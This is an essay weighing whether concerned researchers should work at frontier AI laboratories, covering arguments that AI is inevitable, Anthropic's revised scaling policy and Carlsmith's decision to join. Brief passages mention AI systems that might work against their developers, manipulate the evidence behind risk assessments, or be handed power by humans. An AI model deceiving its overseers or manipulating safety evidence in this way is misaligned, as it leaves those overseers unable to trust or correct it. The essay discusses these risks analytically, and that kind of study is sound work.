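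The last step is the claim by Barnett and colleagues that systems that replace workers will be more competitive in the long run, although many people hope AI will remain a tool that helps workers. They say it helps workers now because its abilities are limited. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory whose engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If AI could review the code equally well, a laboratory that kept the engineers in the process would be slower than one that didn't.

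### Existence, timing and responsibility

The argument is easy to stretch, because people often run together three different claims:

1. The technology will exist at some time.
2. It will arrive on the present schedule and in the present form.
3. Nobody is responsible for bringing it about.

Barnett and colleagues mostly argue that the technology will exist. They do write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same way whatever we choose, but they concede that delay and regulation may be possible. They end by advertising for engineers to "accelerate the inevitable", which would be pointless if the timing were fixed. They never say outright that nobody is responsible, though they call the choice between assisting workers and replacing them a false one.

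Suppose engineers know that an old tower block will have to come down one day. That doesn't mean it must come down this year, or while people are living in it. Someone who demolished it tonight with the residents asleep inside could not defend himself by saying it would have had to come down eventually.

Some people who accept much of the determinists' case still think that people can affect how the technology arrives and who benefits. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, compares how countries left the British Empire. Independence was coming for all of them, but Canada and Australia got there slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Speeding up AI gives a society less time to prepare, and the people who do it are making a choice they should defend. In *Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong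 essay, senyakk agrees that automation is inevitable but argues that the distribution of its consequences, including who owns the machines and who benefits, is still open.

Timing can matter even if the technology is certain to arrive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a disaster would do 50 units of harm and waiting five years would reduce the benefits of AI from 10 units to 8.

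| When AI arrives | Benefit if it goes well | Chance of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 10% | 4.0 |
| In five years, after safety has improved | 8 | 5% | 5.1 |
| In five years, with no improvement | 8 | 10% | 2.2 |

Waiting is worth it here if it brings the risk below about 7%. If the extra years wouldn't make AI any safer, they would only postpone the benefits. The disagreement is then about what people would learn in that time, which doesn't depend on whether the technology is inevitable.

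*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) has a fuller mathematical model, in which people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Restraint now also preserves the option of halting later if the technology proves too dangerous. A determinist would deny that this option exists, but the table above doesn't rely on it. The paper also gives an argument against waiting. It argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a great deal and more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

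Even if AI would arrive on the same day and in the same form whatever anyone did, the people who built it would still have caused it. Whether they were to blame would be a separate question.

### What independent invention shows

Independent invention is good evidence that no single inventor was necessary, but much weaker evidence that a refusal by many people would fail. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, though whether a particular AI researcher is as easy to replace is a separate question. But Hall and Héroult both wanted to succeed, and Barnett and colleagues don't describe anyone trying to stop them. The examples are also all completed inventions, and historians may never hear of a device that several people thought of and all abandoned.

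Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* responds to Mechanize section by section. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved, and Drago thinks the determinism of Mechanize's founders serves to excuse people from blame. He has a commercial stake too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each answer to one person.

Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though labourers could have pushed carts. People in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state. Builders lost the Roman method of making concrete for nearly two thousand years. These cases count against the claim that societies develop the same things in the same order. They are weaker evidence that people can steer technology, because we don't know that any Aztecs considered carts and rejected them.

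A determinist can reply that wheeled transport did eventually reach Mexico. Drago says this makes the theory unfalsifiable, and he is right about any version without a deadline. The narrower claim, about technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, could be tested if someone named the qualifying technologies beforehand. Barnett and colleagues say AI qualifies. But they already know how past cases turned out, so they can easily explain away the exceptions. For example, they exclude human cloning because its competitive advantages would take decades or centuries to appear. A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread in which Kulveit, an AI researcher, criticises the essay, thinks that making millions of copies of the greatest mathematicians would be an immense advantage.

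Renewable energy is a better example for Drago. Governments and investors supported it while it cost more than fossil fuels, until it became competitive. He wants the same for AI that assists people, and argues that such systems could improve quickly because they have more potential customers among individuals than automation has among companies. The comparison is weak because solar panels and coal plants both make electricity, so solar only had to become cheap, whereas an assistant has to compete with a system that needs no human worker at all. The example of the thousand robots suggests that this will get harder as AI improves. Drago says he can't guarantee that his approach would work, and that Mechanize can't guarantee its own.

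### Technologies that people tried to hold back

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes many technologies that people delayed, restricted or abandoned. The table combines some of his cases with others from the Mechanize essay and the LessWrong thread.

| Technology | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned its export in the early 19th century | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
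| Strong encryption | The US government classed it as a munition in the 1990s | The restrictions collapsed within five years |
| Silk | Chinese emperors seem to have imposed the death penalty for revealing the method | The method took centuries to spread west |
| Firearms in Japan | The Tokugawa shoguns banned them | The ban lasted about 250 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments undertook or considered some 31 to 38 programmes | They abandoned most of the programmes, but several countries have the weapons |
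| Ten-gigaton bombs | The physicist Edward Teller planned them | Nobody built one |
| Human cloning | Countries around the world stopped it | It has not gone ahead in the generation since it became feasible |

Mechanize's best examples, machinery and encryption, are of governments trying to keep a technology from other people who wanted it. Britain kept using the machines it tried to withhold. Leading AI developers who decided to slow down would instead be restraining themselves, though they would face the same difficulty if others could catch up and carry on. Silk is a striking exception, because China kept an enormously valuable method from the West for centuries. But the commenter who raised the example admits that secrets were easier to keep then.

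The history of nuclear weapons offers evidence both for and against the view that a technology will come whatever anyone does. International efforts didn't stop several countries from building the bomb, but most weapons programmes ended without one, and there are fewer weapons now than at the peak of the Cold War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what scholars have learned from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. One lesson they draw is that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Still, for a short time, influential people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly on the bomb. The same could happen with AI, although the precedent gives little reason to expect success.

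No case in the table closely resembles AI. Two of Mechanize's founders made this point in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which is earlier and more carefully worded than the essay. They note that few, if any, past technologies could have raised output tenfold, so there is little history of regulating such technologies. They conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, but see no compelling reason to be confident that it could do so for several decades.

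Maas argues that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned no money during development, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI, whose developers can sell each improvement as they make it. The causes of restraint in some of his cases are also uncertain. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the limits of batteries may have mattered at least as much. Maas says that many of his roughly 160 candidate cases need much more investigation.

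The historical record gives some support to the determinist view that a valuable technology will eventually exist. It gives much less support to determinism about when the technology will arrive, who will have it and how much of it there will be, which matter most to people alive now. Barnett and colleagues treat one generation without human cloning as too short to prove anything. For an AI researcher, a delay of one generation would cover most of her career and give others that much more time to work on making the systems safe.

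### How belief in inevitability affects the race

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the belief that the technology is inevitable from the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 1983, Vinge was more certain that machines would transform humanity than he was about how. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must assume that intelligence doesn't need a biological brain, that long-run history is a guide to the future and that technology will keep growing exponentially, and that anyone who calls the outcome inevitable must be certain of all three. They doubt that technical expertise can settle such questions.

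Confident predictions have a poor record, whether they expected technology to accelerate or level off. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Surveys of experts are unreliable too. In one set of polls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on, about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

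This criticism is stronger against predictions of when AI will replace workers than against the view that it eventually will. Barnett and colleagues could drop exponential growth from their argument and keep most of the rest. Some of the sceptical evidence that Fisher and Severini cite, such as falling research productivity across many fields, predates METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. That finding makes rapid progress more plausible, but it doesn't show that nobody could slow it down.

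Fisher and Severini's more important claim is that the belief that AI is inevitable can make itself true. If enough powerful competitors think AI is bound to come, each will try to build it first. Fisher and Severini don't measure this effect, but the stag hunt predicts it, and participants in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment did trade more when they thought others were trading. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a more general version of the point from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. A forecast that is true because people believe it could stop being true if they stopped believing it, unlike a forecast of something fixed by physics.

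According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments can still preserve the option of restraining AI, but they may lose it if they do nothing. More countries are acquiring AI chips, and companies are publishing ways to train models on computers spread over many sites. Laboratories are also racing to automate AI research, which could remove the ability to restrict it. Nobody knows at what point restraint will become impossible, and people may recognise that point only after passing it. If this is right, researchers who automate their own work may be helping to make the technology inevitable.

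Kulveit objects that determinists treat humanity's present failure to coordinate as permanent. He thinks people could build tools for making decisions together, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. A critic in the same thread replies that such a change might take 100 to 500 years, while the problem will arrive in 10 to 50. This reply is strong, because Kulveit gives no timetable and doesn't describe the tools in the thread. He also accuses Mechanize's founders of inventing justifications for the work they have staked their careers on. Another commenter answers that they seem to have held similar views well before they started the company. Whether their argument is sound doesn't depend on their motives.

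### Whether full automation would be good

Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation is desirable. If they are right, the people who bring it about need no excuse, and it makes little difference whether others would have done the same. But if full automation would be harmful, its inevitability is a poor reason to hurry, because hurrying would only bring the harm sooner.

They expect enormous benefits. Machines that do all the work could create vast wealth and discover cures that extend billions of lives. They might even end chronic pain and increase people's capacity for joy. Every year of delay would then mean more deaths, which is a serious argument against waiting. In the LessWrong thread, Barnett adds that violent takeover by AI is unlikely and that a pause wouldn't meaningfully reduce the risk. His view matches the last row of the table of invented numbers, where waiting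 only postpones the benefits. The essay claims that the benefits will probably far exceed the downsides, but it doesn't identify the downsides or try to estimate them.

The main doubt is whether most people would share in the wealth once nobody needed their labour. Barnett himself, in an earlier article that Drago quotes, guessed that within 20 years wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below what a person needs to survive, and within 100 years a 2 in 3 chance. He answers that people could live on government welfare, investments, charity or help from relatives instead of wages, and that an economy that rich could easily provide for everyone. Mechanize points out that high-income countries already redistribute on a massive scale, even though the rich would presumably prefer that they didn't.

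But those countries still depend on their citizens' work, which gives governments a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Drago compares a fully automated economy to states that live on oil. Mechanize cites Qatar, which shares its wealth with its citizens, but Drago argues that in most oil states the rulers profit while the people suffer. *Water Above the Ocean* raises the same worry. Barnett concedes that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AI might then be bad for human welfare.

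The oil states are only an analogy, and a fully automated economy could be so much richer that even a small tax would support everyone. But most people would benefit only if somebody made sure the wealth reached them. Barnett also thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, for humans to hand power to AI systems peacefully, through legal and economic processes. Humans who had handed over power might be unable to enforce the redistribution his argument depends on.

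## The view that careful people should take part

A researcher may believe that people can still delay AI but expect several companies to keep building it for the rest of her career. She then has to decide whether people like her do more good inside those companies or outside them. Many who join argue that if powerful AI is coming, people who worry about it should build it, because otherwise people who worry less will.

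Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, briefly makes this argument. Anthropic believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but develops it anyway as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company thinks it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety.

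The bet pays off only if three things are true:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not the careful laboratory takes part.
2. By taking part, the laboratory makes the outcome safer.
3. This benefit is greater than the harm it does by adding to the race.

The third doesn't follow from the first, because one more company may still bring the technology forward.

### Why Anthropic wants to be at the frontier

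Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for doing safety research on the most capable models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and problems change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

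Anthropic conceded that this creates a difficult trade-off, since safety research at the frontier can speed up the development of dangerous systems. As an example of its own restraint, it said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for research instead of releasing it, and begun to release it only when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's plans depended on how hard it would be to make AI safe. If this proved easy, its work would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner. If it proved hard but possible, the research might prevent a catastrophe. If it proved impossible, Anthropic would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous systems. Taking part could therefore help even in the worst case, if Anthropic recognised in time that AI could not be made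 safe and could convince others.

The researcher Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found Anthropic's argument unpersuasive because Anthropic didn't discuss anyone's incentives. He thought its founders, funders and staff would all have strong reasons to go faster, and asked why they would resist. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

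There is now some evidence on his second question. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that some companies have added comparable filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". The timing is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the other companies, but METR was promoting such frameworks in the same year, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause.

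OpenAI made much the same argument in its 2018 charter, before Anthropic existed. It said that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised that if another careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

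### The pledge to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 partly answered doubts about incentives. It listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which explicitly covered training more powerful models.

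The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. In the stag hunt described earlier, a laboratory does worse by pacing alone than by racing along with its rival, and Anthropic claims that pacing alone may leave the rest of the world worse off too.

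Anthropic also gave three practical reasons. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. And Anthropic's test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high.

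The ambiguity of the tests also weakens Anthropic's 2023 argument for taking part. In the worst case, the company planned to convince the world with evidence, but it now reports that such evidence can stay inconclusive while more powerful models come out.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it will grade itself on, and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

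| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
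| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The argument for taking part assumes that a careless rival is close behind, and neither commitment to delay applies in that situation. Both commitments cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has run at 1.9 times its earlier rate, which is close to that threshold, though METR used a different baseline.

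Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives his own reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, which would have harmed the company badly with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed those thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look deluded and encourage its competitors. Pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, he thinks, but he can't specify them well enough to promise it in advance.

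Karnofsky also denies that laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that some companies close to the frontier would treat any pause as an opportunity. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of others pausing, but it would gain from an enforceable agreement that slowed everyone down. If some companies don't want even a joint pause, only outside pressure, such as regulation, could slow them. Karnofsky declines to name these companies, which makes his claim hard to check.

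The change also affects how far people can trust Anthropic. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions, and considers the rewrite a broken promise. Karnofsky points out that the company always kept the right to revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more forgiving of how Anthropic made the change than of the original promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that openly breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later.

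A researcher who joined Anthropic because she expected it to stop by itself when its models became too dangerous has lost most of her reason for joining, since Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long because its own policy called for it. If she joined to study how models misbehave, that work is as useful as it was before.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, three months before the change, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving the grant-making organisation to help design Claude's character. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a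 risk on everyone.

He also doesn't believe that any company has an adequate plan. If AI systems far more capable than people turn out to be hard to control, the best plan he knows of is to have weaker systems do much of the safety research, quickly and under commercial pressure, even though those systems might be unreliable or even working against their developers. He concludes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger of building it. He thinks the only workable justification is that someone else will otherwise build it, but adds that people can easily abuse this argument. His example is a person who says that others will build it anyway and wants to be part of the action.

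He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. Companies will have to decide what their models value and how they behave, and he thinks his background suits him to that work. He also wanted to see how a laboratory operates after years of writing about them from a distance. He takes seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, which better instructions wouldn't fix. He answers that even an obedient model might do terrible things if its developers worded its instructions badly, and that the line between obeying and disobeying is often unclear.

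Carlsmith tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. A leading laboratory can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, set an example and give governments credible warnings, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than most. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this exercise can mislead unless one also imagines what its staff would be doing instead, since many of them might be doing safety research elsewhere.

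He does not think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does. He thinks it may eventually have to leave the race and work only on safety research and advocacy. He wished he were more confident that it would do so, and he warned that companies could revise voluntary safety policies as competition became fiercer, which Anthropic did three months later.

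A commenter on the essay called it "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and thought Carlsmith should campaign for an international treaty instead. The challenge is fair, since someone who supports a global halt could work for one directly. Carlsmith had already argued in the essay that people will need to know how to make AI safe even if a halt succeeds, because most proposed halts are meant to buy time for that research. But he declines to explain how he compared the job with his other options, so readers can't judge whether it was the best one.

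### Company and person

Carlsmith thinks some people are right to work on safety even at companies that do more harm than good. He starts by assuming that joining a harmful company does harm, because a new employee adds to whatever her employer is doing, but her own work may counteract that harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's presence in the race adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and a researcher's safety work there removes 0.1 points. Whether she should stay then depends on how much of the added risk is due to her. This calculation does not yet account for who would replace her if she left.

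| Her share of the laboratory's added risk | Risk she adds | Risk she removes | Effect of her staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | 0.002 points | 0.1 points | 0.098 points safer |
| A twentieth | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | No change |
| A tenth | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points more dangerous |

The laboratory is equally harmful in every row, so she can't decide whether to stay just by knowing that it is harmful. Knowing that a laboratory made the world safer overall wouldn't be enough either, because an engineer there who only sped up training could still be making things worse.

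At a company with thousands of employees, a researcher who automates the work of hundreds of colleagues may account for far more than a thousandth of the added risk. The calculation is therefore less favourable to people who automate AI research than to most of their colleagues.

The assumed benefit of 0.1 points is also generous. If a thousand people each reduced the risk by that much, they would remove 100 points in total, which is more than the entire risk. So although 0.1 points sounds small, very few people can have that large an effect.

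This calculation treats each researcher as if she were deciding alone. Carlsmith mentions another approach, in which she should ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as she does made the same choice. Anthropic already employs a large part of the AI safety community. He worries that this encourages groupthink, makes people reluctant to criticise the company and takes talent from governments and nonprofits, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem. The thousandth safety researcher to join may do much less good than the tenth, and perhaps more harm.

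Staying may be impermissible even if the sum favours it. Someone may think it wrong to help impose a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it, even when her taking part reduces that risk. Carlsmith recognises this as a separate question. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, without offering a full argument. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, rejects this reasoning.

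### Whether every laboratory can say the same

Any laboratory can claim that its rivals would do worse. These claims can't all be true, but one of them may be. A researcher choosing a laboratory should want evidence beyond the laboratory's word, just as an employer would want evidence from a job candidate who says she is the best.

The best evidence is behaviour that requires a company to give something up. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 counts in its favour, while the dropped pledge counts against it, although Anthropic dropped it openly and before it would have had to pause. Neither is strong evidence of what Anthropic would do now if caution meant losing its place at the frontier. Carlsmith himself distrusts any case for Anthropic that relies on it making crippling commercial sacrifices.

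A more serious problem is that a laboratory can be more careful than its rivals and still make the race worse. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that claimed to care most about safety, were speeding up AI by competing with each other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually raises the chance of disaster. If each group that distrusts the existing laboratories starts its own, the race may get more dangerous even if every founder is sincere.

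That objection applies more to founding a laboratory than to joining one. A researcher who takes a job at Anthropic today doesn't create a new competitor, though she may make an existing one stronger. She also needs some idea of when she would leave, because there may always be a less careful company close behind.

### Money and reputation

Laboratories pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. Suppose a safety researcher holds $2 million of it and has to advise on a delay that would reduce the company's value by 20%. The delay would cost her $400,000. She might recommend it anyway, but she has a reason to find the evidence for it unconvincing, and the evidence is often ambiguous.

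Carlsmith acknowledges this conflict of interest. As a precaution, he keeps his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic, or see its equity and his other AI investments lose value. He admits some risk of bias remains. When a reader asked why he would take equity at all, he replied that he would accept it for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and that he might give it up later.

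This protects him from needing the money, but he could still want it. Planning to donate the equity doesn't remove the conflict either, because a donor also hopes her shares will rise. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would reduce the conflict more, though they could still lose their salaries by making trouble.

One Anthropic employee answered that equity hardly affected his or her judgement, and that friends, status and a stable job influenced it more. That may be true, but people are poor judges of their own biases, and those other influences would bias them the same way as the money. Karnofsky's account of the old safety policy is better evidence, since he felt the pressure during actual risk assessments. But in an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready*, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his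 spouse. None of this shows that his arguments are wrong, but it's a good reason for people with no stake in the company to check them.

Careful people may also make a laboratory look safer than it is. If someone who has spent years writing about the dangers of AI joins a company, outsiders may reasonably assume he approves of how it behaves. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to prevent this, and he lists several disagreements with Anthropic. He also agreed terms that let him write about AI without the company's approval, except when he writes about his work there. But far more people will hear that Anthropic hires philosophers who worry about AI than will read his reservations, and he says he won't feel obliged to object every time he disagrees.

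He does think his choice should count as a limited endorsement of Anthropic, since he would be less comfortable working at some of its competitors. If that judgement is sound, it gives outsiders useful information. Other staff could reduce the remaining problem by saying publicly what they disagree with, and outsiders would have more reason to trust a laboratory that let them do so.

### Safety roles and capability roles

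Mowshowitz distinguishes people who make AI safer from people who make it more capable. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he says that someone worried about extinction can reasonably take a safety job at a laboratory if she first satisfies herself that the work is legitimate and won't in effect improve capabilities. He adds that she should be ready to leave at once if the laboratory asks her to do something harmful.

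He thinks it is indefensible for someone with those worries to build more capable models in the hope of gaining experience or influence. He says that at most a few thousand people directly advance the frontier, and that people can learn about AI in plenty of other jobs. He also doubts that people keep their original aims inside such companies, since few of those who leave after three years are unchanged.

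Wiblin replied that advisers he respects disagree completely about this, and that some think it would be foolish to turn down any job at a leading laboratory. He thought the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would welcome a general slowdown but doubt that slowing one laboratory slightly would change much. Asked for the best case for going faster, Mowshowitz said that a responsible laboratory with a large lead might have more time and resources to spend on safety at the end, though he was not convinced by this argument.

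Even before laboratories automated their research, many projects fell on both sides of his line. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic maintains that it was real safety research, because later safety methods depended on it and because profitable safety methods encourage companies to invest in more of them. Both points can be true while the method also speeds up the race. The same essay names Constitutional AI, a safety method that uses written principles to reduce the need for human feedback, as an early sign of AI accelerating AI research.

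Automation makes it much harder to separate safety research from capabilities research. In Anthropic's trial on supervising stronger models, agents worked on a safety problem by designing and running their own experiments, which capabilities research also requires. A researcher who builds such agents may have a safety job and sincerely care about safety. But if another team can use her agents to improve the next model, she may still have advanced capabilities more than most capabilities researchers have.

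Building a general research agent would therefore seldom count as safety work under Mowshowitz's test unless the laboratory kept the agent for safety research, which a laboratory in a close race has little reason to do. Checking what the agents produce seems more likely to count. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate it, so someone has to check whether it is genuine.

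But a tool that checked code reliably would also ease the bottleneck in human review and let the laboratory move faster. Anthropic could use the time saved to test its models more thoroughly or to release them sooner. The researcher who built the tool would probably not make that decision, so before she starts she needs to know who will, and whether she would be willing to leave if they chose the earlier release.

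## The view that one should refuse even if others would do the work

Some philosophers would say that a researcher who resigns because her laboratory released a model too early may be right to leave, even if she knows a colleague will take over her tasks the next day. Those who urged her to stay can object that she has achieved nothing, but these philosophers would answer that people are responsible for what they do themselves as well as for how things turn out.

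### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that whether an action is right depends only on how good or bad its total consequences are. Bernard Williams attacks it, partly with a story that the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reproduces for students.

George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the research will go on without George. If George refuses, the post will go to a rival with no scruples,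 who would pursue the work with more zeal.

On Smart's theory, George should take the job, since his family would gain and the weapons would probably arrive later. The older chemist applies the reasoning of Anthropic's "calculated bet" to a single job when he argues that if the work will happen anyway, a reluctant person had better do it. George has a weaker case for joining than a careful AI researcher, who might find a dangerous fault in a model. George can help only by doing the job less well than his rival would, and his employer may notice that he is doing it badly.

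One of Williams's two complaints about the utilitarian answer, according to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of class notes, is that utilitarianism holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this negative responsibility. On this view, if George turns the job down, he is responsible for what his zealous rival does in it.

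Williams puts more emphasis on his complaint about integrity, by which he means acting from the convictions and projects around which a person has built her life, rather than honesty. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of these convictions, and utilitarianism requires him to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more good. George must therefore make weapons if his rival would do the work keenly, though he could refuse if the rival were lazy. Williams thinks that someone who was always ready to drop his deepest commitments for such reasons would become alienated from his own actions.

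A utilitarian can reply that refusing might be better overall if the job would make George wretched, or if his refusal would inspire other chemists. The University of Notre Dame lists these among the "remote effects" that utilitarians use to soften their conclusion. Williams finds them inadequate. George would be wretched because he believes the work is wrong, and a utilitarian who thinks it is right has to regard his misery as a mistake he should get over. His example would influence other chemists only if they heard about it.

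George might also ask what would happen if every chemist refused. Smart has a good answer, which is that some people may do a thing while others don't. George has to decide in a world where his rival will say yes. Smart calls it "rule worship" when someone keeps a rule even though breaking it would do more good. He thinks anyone who puts a rule ahead of preventing avoidable suffering must answer a charge of heartlessness.

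Williams didn't think that integrity should always come first. In his other example, summarised in Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”*, a traveller called Jim must either shoot one captive or watch another man kill twenty. Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot, and objected only that utilitarianism makes this look obvious. His view therefore gives little support to a researcher who leaves when she could clearly prevent a catastrophe by staying. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the captives are begging him to accept, whereas an AI researcher is guessing at both outcomes, and the people she would put at risk haven't asked her to do anything.

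### Two shooters

Integrity gives George a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on changing the result. A person can also cause an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens, so a researcher may have caused harm by doing her work even if the same harm would have happened without her.

Suppose two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If only one of them had fired, the man would still have died. So if a person caused a death only when it wouldn't have happened without them, neither gunman would have caused this one, even though their bullets killed him.

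Philosophers and lawyers often use a better test. An action is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. A's shot, A's aim and the man's position were enough without B. The set would not be enough without A's shot, so A's shot was a cause. The same reasoning applies to B.

| What happens | Would the man have died if A hadn't fired? | Did A's shot kill him? |
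|---|---|---|
| Only A fires | No | Yes |
| A and B fire fatal shots at once | Yes | Yes, and so did B's |
| A fires a fatal shot while C waits, ready to fire if A doesn't | Yes | Yes |
| A misses and B's shot is fatal | Yes | No |

A researcher who says that a colleague would have written her code if she hadn't is usually in the position of A, who shoots someone while C waits to fire if A doesn't. C was willing to kill, but he killed nobody because he never fired.

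A utilitarian would ask only whether refusing really makes no difference, a question that the philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed in 1975. Suppose A has been hired to shoot a man, C will do it if A refuses, and A would spend the fee on an operation that saves a child. The man dies either way, but the child lives only if A fires. Under Smart's utilitarian theory, A should fire. Many people would hesitate, which suggests that they care who does the killing as well as how many die, though their hesitation doesn't prove them right.

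### Complicity and the conditions for responsibility

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz starts from the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned much the same if any one crew had stayed home. If each airman is responsible only for the difference he made, hardly any of them is responsible for anything, though together they killed about 25,000 people.

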